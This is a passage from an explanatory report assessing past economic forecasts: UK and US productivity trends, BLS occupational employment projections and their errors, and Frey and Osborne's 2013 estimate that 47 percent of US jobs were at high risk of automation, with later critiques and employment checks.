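Alan Greenspan was right to distrust the early data, but accurate data would have closed only about a third of the gap between the estimated trend and later growth. The rule gives a trend for 1997 of 1.0 percent with the original figures and 1.7 percent with the figures as they stood in 2004. Growth over the nine years after 1997 was above 3 percent.

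### The British recovery that did not come

British forecasters faced a larger change in productivity growth and took much longer to accept it. In Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a physicist fitted two growth rates to the official data. The best fit was 2.1 percent a year until early 2005 and 0.48 percent since. Economists usually date the change to the 2008 financial crisis.

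The OBR repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would recover. In November 2017 it gave more weight to the weak years since the financial crisis and cut its forecast sharply, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). The Guardian's *The new projection for productivity growth is 4.6% lower* (2017) reports that the OBR now expected output per hour at the start of 2022 to be 4.6 percent lower than it had forecast in spring 2017. It trimmed its forecast again in March 2020, partly because of Brexit.

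In March 2025, the OBR still expected productivity growth to reach about 1.25 percent. The Resolution Foundation notes that this was roughly halfway between the 2.2 percent of the decade before the crisis and the 0.5 percent of the decade after it. That month, the OBR acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts of the trend had been too optimistic.

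The next downgrade came in November 2025. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the OBR expects trend growth of 0.7 percent in 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030. Even this lower forecast assumes a partial recovery, to about twice the average rate since 2005.

David Miles of the OBR told City AM that people 15 years earlier had expected GDP to be 30 percent higher than it is (*UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to ‘catastrophically bad’ productivity slowdown*). Productivity accounts for most of the gap. If output per hour grows 2.1 percent a year for 15 years, it ends up 27 percent higher than if it grows 0.48 percent a year.

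The British forecasts were higher than the American learning rule would have produced. If a forecaster starts with an estimate of 2.1 percent in 2008, sees growth of 0.48 percent every year and applies a gain of 0.115, the estimate falls to 0.7 percent by 2025. That happens to match the OBR's new figure for 2026, but in March 2025 the OBR was forecasting 1.25 percent. The extra half-point came from the OBR's assumption that growth would recover, which is not part of the rule.

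A forecast halfway between the old growth rate and the new one is sensible if a return to the old rate and a continuation of the new one seem equally likely. But after several errors in the same direction, forecasters should have put the odds of a full recovery much lower than even. Temporary causes for the weakness were easy to find, starting with the crisis itself. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) adds that high energy prices after 2022 may have weakened productivity, though it finds their effect hard to separate from others. If forecasters set aside each weak year as exceptional, however, they have no data left to show them that the trend has changed.

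Poor data made learning harder in Britain too. Before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised their estimates of a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points within three years, according to IPPR's *Navigating in the fog*. That is larger than the growth rate since 2005. They first reported zero growth for 2023 and have already revised that to a fall of 0.4 percent.

Small changes in these forecasts greatly affect government budgets. The Resolution Foundation calculated that cutting expected productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year would leave the British government £14 billion short in 2029–30.

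### How wide an honest range should be

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts from the size of its past errors. In February 2023 it expected output to grow 1.9 percent a year over five years. Its past forecasts for that horizon had a typical error of 1.2 percentage points, so it gave a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. CBO has published forecasts for eleven years ahead since 1992, but its review of them covers only the first five years because the agency lacks comparable data for longer horizons.

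The learning model gives a rough estimate of forecast errors over longer periods. A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudges the current trend, the trend later changes, or good and bad years don't cancel out. The table shows the typical size of each error in average annual growth, assuming yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points and a gain of 0.115. The errors are independent, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

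| Typical error, in percentage points | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging today's trend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later movement of the trend | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Good and bad years that do not cancel | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Average productivity growth is not much easier to predict over long periods than over short ones. Averaging over more years reduces the noise, but it also gives the trend more time to change, and the two effects nearly offset each other. For a ten-year forecast, a range meant to contain the outcome two-thirds of the time should therefore extend about 0.8 percentage points either side. The survey's four errors in the earlier table were typically slightly larger, at about 1 point, as expected for years so close to a shift in the trend.

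In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median economist expected productivity to grow 1.8 percent a year over ten years, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. The two-thirds range around that forecast is 1.0 to 2.6 percent, so output per hour could be 10 to 29 percent higher after ten years. The 0.2-point increase in the forecast is only a quarter of the typical error of 0.8 points.

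### Forecasts that name no technology

Forecasters of this kind seldom say which technology they expect to raise productivity, and the survey asks only for a number. Edge and colleagues' rule uses only past productivity growth, yet it reproduces the survey's ups and downs, so the economists' beliefs about computers seem to have had little influence on their answers. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence that economists underrated computers in 1997, when the forecasts were low, or overrated them in 2006, when they were high. The record is a better test of how soon anyone can detect a technology's effect in the figures for the whole economy.

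The noise sets a limit on that. Suppose an economist knows the old trend exactly and waits until average growth has moved away from it by twice its margin of error, a common statistical standard. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, the wait is:

years needed = (2 × 1.5 ÷ change in trend)²

A change of 1.5 percentage points in annual productivity growth takes 4 years to stand out, a change of 1 point takes 9, and a change of half a point takes 36. Oliner and Sichel estimated that making and using information technology added 0.72 points to annual growth in the late 1990s. An effect of that size would take 17 years to stand out, but the surge lasted only about ten. Economists who looked at prices, investment and individual industries could detect the effect much sooner.

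CBO does not usually name specific technologies in its forecasts, but its January 2026 forecast lists the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 (CBO 2026). It does not expect a lasting acceleration. Its slides from the following month show the economy's potential growth slowing from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–30 to 1.8 percent in 2031–36 because of slower productivity growth (CBO 2026). Even if the forecast for 2027 and 2028 proved accurate, that would be weak evidence that CBO had judged AI correctly, because the forecast also includes the effects of a 2025 budget law on investment and the supply of labor.

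## US government projections of which occupations will grow or shrink

Unlike most official productivity forecasts, official forecasts of employment by occupation depend on particular technologies. Forecasters have to judge how far word processors will reduce the need for typists, or bar code readers the need for cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has made such judgments since the 1940s, when it began to advise returning veterans on careers. Goldstein (1999), in *The early history of the Occupational Outlook Handbook*, writes that prediction was "more than a little uncomfortable" for a "staid and sober" federal agency. According to the BLS's *Employment Projections*, the agency published its first formal numerical projections in the 1960s. It has released a new ten-year set every year since 2019.

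### From the labor force to one occupation

The agency starts with the whole economy and works down to occupations. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) describes how this method developed up to 1998. Economists estimate the labor force by multiplying the expected population of each age and sex by the fraction likely to want work, then subtract an assumed number of unemployed. They forecast what households, firms and governments will buy, and use an input-output table to calculate how much each industry must produce. Dividing that output by expected productivity gives the industry's employment. Finally, they split each industry's employment among occupations, starting with the existing mix and its past trend, then adjusting for new technology and business practices.

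Suppose insurers employ 1 million people, including 100,000 claims clerks. The agency expects insurers' output to rise 32 percent and output per worker to rise 20 percent, so employment in the industry grows 10 percent (1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10), to 1.1 million. An analyst judges that software will reduce the clerks' share of those jobs by 15 percent, from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. The agency then projects 93,500 clerks, a fall of 6.5 percent. Without the judgment about software, it would have projected a rise of 10 percent.

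*Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) describes the scale the agency gave its analysts for these judgments in the projections to 2000. A change of 5 to 9 percent in an occupation's share was small, 10 to 19 percent moderate, and 20 percent or more significant. The scale had no separate category for much larger changes, such as a machine eliminating half the jobs in an occupation. In the early 1990s the agency added categories for larger changes, including one for 50 percent or more.

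### What the 2014–24 projections added

For 2014–24, the Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in 86 percent of occupational groups, but it projected only about half the actual growth. The agency says that the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic contributed to the difference. But it had already counted on a recovery by assuming full employment in 2024, so this explains less of the difference than it seems to. Some of the rest probably had another cause, such as a larger labor force than the agency expected.

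Comparing shares of employment removes the effect of total growth. For detailed occupations, the absolute gaps between the agency's projected shares and the actual shares in 2024 add up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for a naive benchmark that assumes shares stay the same. These sums count each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the occupation with too few. The agency therefore put 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with 10.55% for the benchmark.

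Because the benchmark assumes no change, its error also measures how much the mix of occupations changed. A net 1,055 of every 10,000 jobs shifted between occupations in ten years, and the agency, using its models and research, anticipated 75 of those shifts, or 7 percent. A forecaster who always got the direction right but predicted only 7 percent of each change would get the same score. If all the changes were equally large, a forecaster who predicted their full size but got the direction right only 54 percent of the time would also get this score.

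The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because statisticians changed the list of occupations during the period, which added unavoidable errors to both sums. The agency also beat the benchmark in 475 of 820 detailed occupations, or 58 percent.

The results for major groups show where the agency's judgment helped. In the table, the benchmark's error is the actual change in a group's share, and the last column is based on the assumption that the agency underestimated that change.

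| Occupational group | Change in share of employment, in points | Agency's error, in points | Part of the change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 | None |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 30% |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 | 8% |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 | 93% |

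The agency's projections were most accurate for healthcare practitioners, where an aging population makes demand easier to predict. It expected the shares of office and computer jobs to change, but by less than a third as much as they did. For healthcare support, it projected a shift of nearly half a percentage point, but the share barely moved.

### Hits and misses between 1988 and 2000

The 1988–2000 projections can now be compared with what happened to office work as computers spread. Alpert and Auyer compared projected and actual growth in 338 occupations. The table gives some of their results, with the figures for cashiers calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *When the future becomes the past* (2003).

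| Occupation | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| File clerks | 10% | 10% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 75% | 71% |
| Registered nurses | 39% | 34% |
| Cashiers | 13% | 42% |
| Hand packers and packagers | −12% | 61% |
| Travel agents | 54% | −6% |
| Word processors and typists | −6% | −51% |
| Garment sewing machine operators | −14% | −52% |

The agency correctly expected more business travel and higher incomes, but in 1988 it did not foresee that travelers would book their own trips online. It expected bar code readers to slow the hiring of cashiers, but cashiers gained more jobs than any other occupation. It projected 61 percent growth in jobs repairing data-processing equipment, but computers became more reliable and began to diagnose their own faults, and the occupation grew only 14 percent.

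Government analysts overestimated automation's effect on machine operators and laborers. They expected the number of these workers to rise 1 percent, but it rose 14 percent, a difference of about 2.1 million jobs. They underestimated automation's effect on secretaries, stenographers and typists, and projected over 1 million too many of them. Leontief and Duchin had made nearly the opposite mistakes. They expected a 56 percent cut in typing labor by 1990. The number of typists did fall by about that much, but between 1988 and 2000.

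Alpert and Auyer also recalculated the projections to find where the errors arose. Perfect forecasts of employment in each industry would have reduced the average error only from 23.2 to 22.6 percent, while perfect forecasts of the mix of occupations within industries would have reduced it to 9.3 percent. Most of the error therefore came from projecting that mix, the step in which analysts judge technology and business practices.

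The handbook gives readers growth categories, from "decline" to "much faster than average", so these matter more to a student than the numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) found that 87 of the 338 occupations ended up in their projected category. Assigning the same categories at random would have matched about 54. Twelve occupations ended up at the opposite end of the scale from their projections. The agency had expected ten of them to decline, but they grew much faster than average.

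*Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compared the same projections with naive benchmarks. The BLS put 7.6 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with 8.4 percent for a benchmark that assumed each occupation's share of jobs would stay the same. The BLS error was 9 percent smaller, close to the 7 percent reduction for 2014–24. The agency's labor force projection of 141.1 million was close to the actual 140.9 million only because two errors offset each other. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, and the BLS had overestimated the share of people who would be in the labor force.

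Better data and models have not clearly made the projections more accurate. The table combines Rosenthal's figures with those of Alpert and Auyer.

| Projection period | Occupations evaluated | Average error | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 20.8% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 22.4% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 21.1% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 24.0% | 72% |
| 1988–2000 | 338 | 23.2% | about 70% |

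The share of occupations whose direction the agency projected correctly fell in later evaluations. This does not prove that the agency got worse, because those evaluations cover many more occupations, and small occupations are harder to project. Of the 96 occupations that moved in the unexpected direction between 1984 and 1995, 80 shrank when the agency had expected them to grow.

### Fifty years of career advice

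Maxim Massenkoff, an economist who now works for the AI company Anthropic, examined a longer record in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction? Evidence from the Occupational Outlook*. He compared the handbook's outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s with later employment, and described his results in a 2026 episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, *Which jobs are future-proofed?* The third of occupations with the best outlooks grew 57 percent over two decades, or 2.3 percent a year, and the third with the worst grew 12 percent, or 0.6 percent a year.

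Some of the outlooks reflect insight into social change. In the 1950s and 1960s the agency expected more work for veterinarians because families were moving to suburbs, where they had room for dogs. In the 1970s it expected less work for barbers because men were growing their hair long. In the 1940s, however, it told telegraph operators that employment in their occupation would probably decline too slowly to cause "heavy, prolonged layoffs". Until the mid-1960s the handbook described the outlook for individual occupations only in words, so any ranking of the early outlooks depends on how a researcher interprets phrases like "continued rapid growth".

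The gap between 57 and 12 percent is large, but much of it comes from trends that were already visible. An occupation that has grown quickly for ten years usually keeps growing. Massenkoff found that the handbook did only slightly better than extending each occupation's past growth. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) summarizes this finding: the official forecasts were right about direction but "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends". The handbook can still help a student who does not know the trends, but its record is weak evidence that experts can predict how a new technology will change an occupation before employment begins to change.

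Extending past trends does not always work well either. Stekler and Thomas found that, for the nine major occupational groups between 1988 and 2000, continuing the past change in each group's share put 4.5 percent of jobs in the wrong group, compared with 3.1 percent for assuming no change and 2.1 percent for the agency's projections. For industries, however, extending past growth ranked 174 of them as well as the agency did, and it identified 13 of the 20 fastest growers, compared with the agency's 12.

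### Caution or ignorance

Heppner's *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2024) argues that the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually gets the direction of change right but has understated total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most extreme example, the bureau projected that the number of data scientists would grow 23 percent, and it grew 553 percent. Some of that growth may come from reclassifying existing workers, since data scientists had no category of their own until the 2018 list of occupations.

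The earlier projections also fit this description. For 1988–2000, the agency expected 39 of the 338 occupations to grow more than 30 percent, and 107 did. It underestimated the growth of professional jobs three times in a row:

| Professional specialty occupations | 1980–90 | 1984–95 | 1988–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected growth | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Actual growth | 37% | 36% | 40% |

Rosenthal found "a reluctance to project employment declines" in the 1984–95 projections, which included only 39 declines. The agency changed its procedures and projected 125 declines for 1996–2006.

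But a forecaster with limited knowledge should make projections that vary less than the outcomes. If a forecaster cannot tell which occupations will boom, the best guess for most of them is close to the average. The rule for keeping squared errors as small as possible is:

spread of forecasts = correlation between forecasts and outcomes × spread of outcomes

Stekler and Thomas found a correlation of 0.43 between the rankings of projected and actual growth for 1988–2000. If the growth rates themselves were similarly correlated, the ideal projections would have varied only 43 percent as much as actual growth, understating the variation by a factor of 2.3, which is within Heppner's range. Understatement of this size therefore does not by itself show that the agency was too timid.

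The occupations the agency singled out are a better test. The 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest were projected to grow by an average of 55 percent. Calculated from Alpert and Auyer's figures, they grew by about 65 percent, while total employment also grew 6 points more than projected. The 20 occupations that actually grew fastest averaged 110 percent, but most of them were not on the agency's list. Half of the 20 occupations with the largest projected job losses gained jobs. Doubling all the agency's projections would have made many of these errors worse.

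The argument that the agency was too cautious is stronger for declines that were already under way. Heppner criticizes the agency for expecting the long decline of secretarial and administrative jobs to level off. The group results for 2014–24 support this criticism, since the agency foresaw only 30 percent of the change in the share of office jobs. A forecaster could correct this error by extending established declines further, without claiming to know which occupation will collapse next.

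### AI in the projections to 2034

Critics say the method reacts to technology too late, because a trend enters the data only after employers have begun to change whom they hire. On The Indicator from Planet Money, an economist at the agency partly agreed. She said that historical data cannot reveal a trend that has not yet started, and gave AI as an example. Her team therefore researches emerging technologies and adjusts the initial estimates.

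The agency's past errors give it a reason to make those adjustments gradually. In 1988 its analysts expected automation to eliminate many packing and assembly jobs, and their projections would have been less accurate if they had given that expectation more weight. Analysts can also revise a cautious projection the next year if a technology spreads faster than they expected, but annual revisions are less help to a student who has already spent four years training for a shrinking occupation.

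Massenkoff and McCrory offer a way to estimate how much AI affects the agency's 2024–34 projections, published in 2025. They calculated what share of each occupation's tasks people were already using Anthropic's model Claude to do at work, counting automated use in full and other use at half weight. For every 10 percentage points higher an occupation scores, its projected growth is 0.6 points lower. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, which corresponds to projected growth 4.5 points lower over ten years than in an occupation where nobody uses Claude.

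The relationship could have causes other than AI. Data entry also scores high, but the agency projected a decline in those jobs as early as 1988. Massenkoff and McCrory found no relationship between the projections and an exposure score based only on which tasks language models could in theory speed up. This suggests the agency has not lowered its projections simply because AI could do a task. It still expects jobs for information security analysts to grow 29 percent by 2034, because cyberattacks are becoming more common.

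Even if AI accounts for all 4.5 points and its true effect is three times as large, programmers would lose only 13.5 points of growth over a decade, which is far less disruption than many readers inferred from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure.

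## The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes normal technical progress in its projections, which therefore leave out machines that few firms have bought yet. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, wanted to judge the effects of such machines. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they assessed which of the US jobs that existed in 2010 computers and robots could take over, and estimated that 47 percent were at high risk. By January 2020, the study had more than 5,000 citations, according to Wolters.

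### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Most economists had assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data, had removed this limit. They argued that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative work, and social work such as negotiating or caring for people.

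Frey and Osborne took their descriptions of occupations from O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks and skills that jobs require. Their data covered 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of US employment. With a group of machine learning researchers, they first labeled 70 occupations by hand, choosing ones whose labels they felt confident about. They read each job description and gave the occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, assuming the necessary data existed, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

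Next, they described every occupation with nine O*NET ratings that stand for the bottlenecks. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

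They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to relate the nine numbers to the 70 labels. The classifier calculates a score *f* for each occupation, which is similar for occupations with similar numbers, and turns it into a probability of automation:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a score of 3 gives 0.95. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labeled, so its result could differ from a label that did not fit the general pattern. They had labeled waiters as safe, for example, but the classifier rated them as automatable.

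Finally, they counted the jobs in each range of probability. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these held 47 percent of all jobs. Occupations below 0.3 were classed as low risk and held 33 percent, and those in between held 19 percent.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and checking it against the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labeled automatable and another labeled safe, it assigned the automatable one a higher probability of automation about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the labels follow a pattern. If the researchers had consistently overestimated what computers could do, the classifier would have reproduced the error.

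Some of the labels are hard to defend. Coelli and Borland point to accountants and auditors, whom the researchers considered fully automatable although their tasks include interviewing staff and advising on accounting systems. The researchers also assumed that data would be available, but 12 of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations labeled automatable require at least an average amount of information gathering. The data would therefore have had to come partly from the workers whom the computers were replacing. Wolters questions some of the resulting probabilities, such as 18 percent for airline pilots and 93 percent for drivers of industrial trucks, although autopilots already do most of the flying on a typical passenger flight.

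The probabilities also contradict one of the bottlenecks. If robots lack dexterity, jobs that require it should be safer, but the average manual dexterity score is 36 in the high-risk occupations and 22 in the low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland got much the same pattern with two simpler statistical models, so they suspect the labels are the problem.

The threshold of 0.7 is arbitrary, and the 47 percent estimate depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using other thresholds. They counted only employees, which gives 48 percent at 0.7.

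| Threshold for high risk | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US jobs above it | 64% | 60% | 48% | 43% | 31% | 17% |

### What "a decade or two" committed them to

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They acknowledged leaving out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for other tasks. With these caveats, the estimate gives no firm date and no number of lost jobs, so nobody can check whether it was right.

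In other passages, Frey and Osborne went further and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers replacing workers in the riskiest occupations "relatively soon". They expected a first wave to replace most transportation, logistics and office workers, and many production workers. Replacement would then slow until engineers overcame the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think this gap between waves is probably an artifact of the method. A classifier of this type, trained on a nearly even mix of ones and zeros, tends to produce probabilities close to zero or one, with few in between. A high probability also doesn't imply an early date, since an occupation can be very likely to disappear eventually and still last for fifty years.

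In 2018 Frey and Osborne denied that the estimate was a prediction, but in a 2020 interview with the New Statesman, Frey called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". It is fairest to assess their ranking of occupations, which they did stand behind, separately from the popular reading that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

### Why later estimates were so much lower

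Researchers elsewhere applied the American probabilities to their own countries' mix of jobs. Wolters reports that they got 59 percent for Germany and about a third for Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. These figures don't independently confirm the American estimate, because they all depend on the same 70 labels.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. They used a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which workers describe their own jobs. They estimated how American workers' answers related to the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne had given their occupations, then used that relationship to calculate a separate probability for each surveyed worker in 21 countries. On average,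 9 percent of workers were at high risk, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

*Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 OECD paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini, used the same survey with a finer list of occupations and questions that matched the bottlenecks more closely. It put 14 percent of jobs at high risk across the countries studied. The US figure was 10 percent, according to a later OECD summary by Hyee. The table also includes a comparison from *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), which rated jobs both ways.

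| Estimate | What it rates | US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2017 | Occupations | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2017 | Individual jobs | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual jobs | 10% |

Differences between jobs within an occupation are the obvious explanation for the drop from 38 to 9 percent, but they need not lower the total very much on their own. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average probability of automation of 0.73. Rating the occupation as a whole puts all 100 at high risk. If 40 of them have a probability of 0.85 and the other 60 have 0.65, rating the workers individually puts only 40 at high risk. However, rating workers individually also moves some people in safer occupations above the threshold, which can offset much of this reduction.

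A second effect probably matters more. The survey answers predict the original probabilities imperfectly, and a model with weak information gives most workers a probability near the average. If such a model moved every probability halfway toward 0.5, an occupation at 0.9 would fall to 0.7, the cutoff for high risk, and only occupations that started above 0.9 would still count. By Coelli and Borland's figures, this would cut the share of jobs at high risk from 48 to 31 percent, even if everyone in an occupation did identical work. If the probabilities moved slightly further, so that only occupations that started above 0.95 still counted, the share would fall to 17 percent.

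Coelli and Borland also doubt that differences within occupations explain the gap. They attribute most of it to the survey data used by Arntz and colleagues, which sort workers into only 39 broad groups and so blur the differences between occupations. The OECD results fit this explanation. According to Osborne and Frey, the median job in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study had a 48 percent probability of automation, and 32 percent of jobs lay between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 percent would therefore have raised the study's headline figure to 46 percent.

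In 2018, Osborne and Frey also objected that the 9 percent study used workers' sex, age, education and income as inputs, so that a taxi driver with a doctorate counts as safer from self-driving cars than one without. This is a fair criticism, although income may partly reflect real differences in what people do at work. They also found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to matter. Even if they do, firms can simplify the work to suit the machine, as farmers with different soils all eventually bought tractors. They suspected that just two or three occupations might account for the OECD's 14 percent. But in figures the OECD later published for 38 broad occupational groups, the share of jobs at high risk averages 18 percent and never exceeds about 50 percent, so three groups could not account for most of the 14 percent.

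Frey and Osborne made a better argument against counting tasks in a later paper. Electric street lights made the lamplighter's tasks unnecessary, though nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A researcher who checked those tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe. Rating individual tasks can therefore underestimate the risk of automation, although rating whole occupations can overestimate it. Arntz and colleagues cite evidence that most of the adjustment to earlier computers came through changes in the tasks within occupations, so history offers some support for both sides.

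None of these studies measured how many jobs would disappear, and Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their 9 percent as a forecast of job losses. The dispute over 9, 14 and 47 percent is mainly about how to extend 70 judgments to the rest of the workforce. Testing whether those judgments were accurate requires employment data.

### Employment after 2013

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew about 7 percent in the high-risk occupations and 11 percent in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicts growth somewhat better than the high-risk category does. Employment grew about 6 percent in an occupation with a probability of 1 and 13 percent in one with a probability of 0, a difference that is unlikely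 to be due to chance. But the probabilities explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

Frey and Osborne claimed that the older distinction between routine and non-routine work was no longer adequate, so Coelli and Borland tested that distinction against Frey and Osborne's probabilities. When they accounted for four broad types of work, the difference associated with the probabilities shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, too little to distinguish from zero. The four types alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation. An index of how much routine work each occupation involves gave a similar result.

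| Type of work | Share of jobs rated high risk | Employment growth, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive (managers, professionals, technicians) | 12% | 12% |
| Routine cognitive (office and sales workers) | 81% | 1% |
| Routine manual (production workers, machine operators, drivers) | 61% | 11% |
| Non-routine manual (food, cleaning, protective and personal services) | 49% | 12% |

The ratings were right about office and sales work, which economists already expected to do badly because so much of it is routine. Frey and Osborne's new prediction was that computers would soon replace drivers and many service workers, but employment in those jobs grew about as fast as it did among managers and professionals.

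Their theory was more accurate than their numbers in one respect. Occupations that need little perception and manual skill grew 6 points more slowly than those in the middle third, as expected if clumsiness limits what robots can do. This pattern was hidden because so many manual jobs had been labeled automatable.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes a test by its economists Georgieff and Milanez that was more favorable to the forecast. They covered 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and split 38 occupational groups into a riskier and a safer half. On average, employment grew 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the safer half. They used Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk ratings, which derive from Frey and Osborne's, so the test of Frey and Osborne's ratings is only indirect. The averages also count small and large occupations equally. Across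 all groups, growth averaged 12 percent with equal weights, but 8.4 percent when larger occupations had more weight.

The OECD concluded that its ratings were good predictors of growth. A gap of 12 points is substantial, but the brief does not compare the ratings with a naive benchmark, such as each occupation's earlier trend, or with a measure of routine work. Coelli and Borland's result suggests that accounting for these could remove much of the gap. One striking exception was food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of all 38 groups, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet gained jobs faster than every group except information technology professionals.

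Countries with more jobs rated at high risk did not see slower job growth, and there was some evidence that their productivity grew faster. Georgieff and Milanez suggest that automation may have lowered prices and raised demand (the scale effect), though they say the evidence is only suggestive.

People with little education were the most exposed, since 74 percent of them worked in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. Even so, their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, mainly because there were fewer of them each year. Job tenure fell somewhat more in the riskier occupations, especially among older workers.

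*Oops*, a 2022 article from ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns for new technology, extends the check to the end of 2021. ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in job losses. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk ranking, had grown 16 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation in the ranking, had fallen 9 percent. ITIF treats the 47 percent as a forecast of jobs that technology would eliminate. Frey and Osborne had said it was not, but the correlation does not depend on ITIF's interpretation.

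The popular reading of the estimate, that 47 percent of US jobs would disappear within a decade or two, has so far been wrong by a wide margin. If the high-risk jobs had been disappearing steadily over twenty years, a quarter would have gone by 2018. Instead, their number had grown by about 7 percent. That growth could still have been consistent with automation that spread slowly at first and sped up later, but the ten-year deadline passed in 2023. US employment in 2024 was well above its 2014 level, so most of the loss would have to happen between 2024 and 2033 for the popular reading to come true within twenty years.

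The ranking of occupations by risk was more accurate over the same decade: office and sales workers' shares of employment fell, and managers' share rose. But office workers' share had already been falling for decades, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted the decline without considering machine learning.

### The same method applied to offshoring

Frey and Osborne borrowed part of their approach from research on offshoring. The economist Alan Blinder had read the O*NET description of each occupation and subjectively rated how easily firms could move the work abroad. Other economists had calculated rankings from O*NET scores alone. Frey and Osborne note Blinder's finding that such rankings could be badly wrong. Some of them ranked lawyers and judges among the easiest workers to replace from abroad and data entry clerks as almost impossible to replace. Frey and Osborne trained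 a classifier on human judgments, hoping to avoid both the bias of personal ratings and the errors of a formula.

In 2009 Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs were offshorable or would be within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would actually leave, but the figure still fed fears that millions of office jobs would go to India. In 2019 Adam Ozimek, an economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, found that 15 of 26 occupations Blinder had rated highly offshorable had gained jobs over about a decade, while 11 had lost them. Together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. A second tier, which Blinder had rated offshorable, had gained more than 1.5 million.

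The comparison with offshoring weakens one defense of the 47 percent estimate, that the machines were not ready yet. Most of the jobs that could have been offshored stayed in the United States, even though moving them required no new machines. Skilled workers were already available abroad, often at much lower cost, and the internet connected them to American firms.

### The authors' second look in 2023

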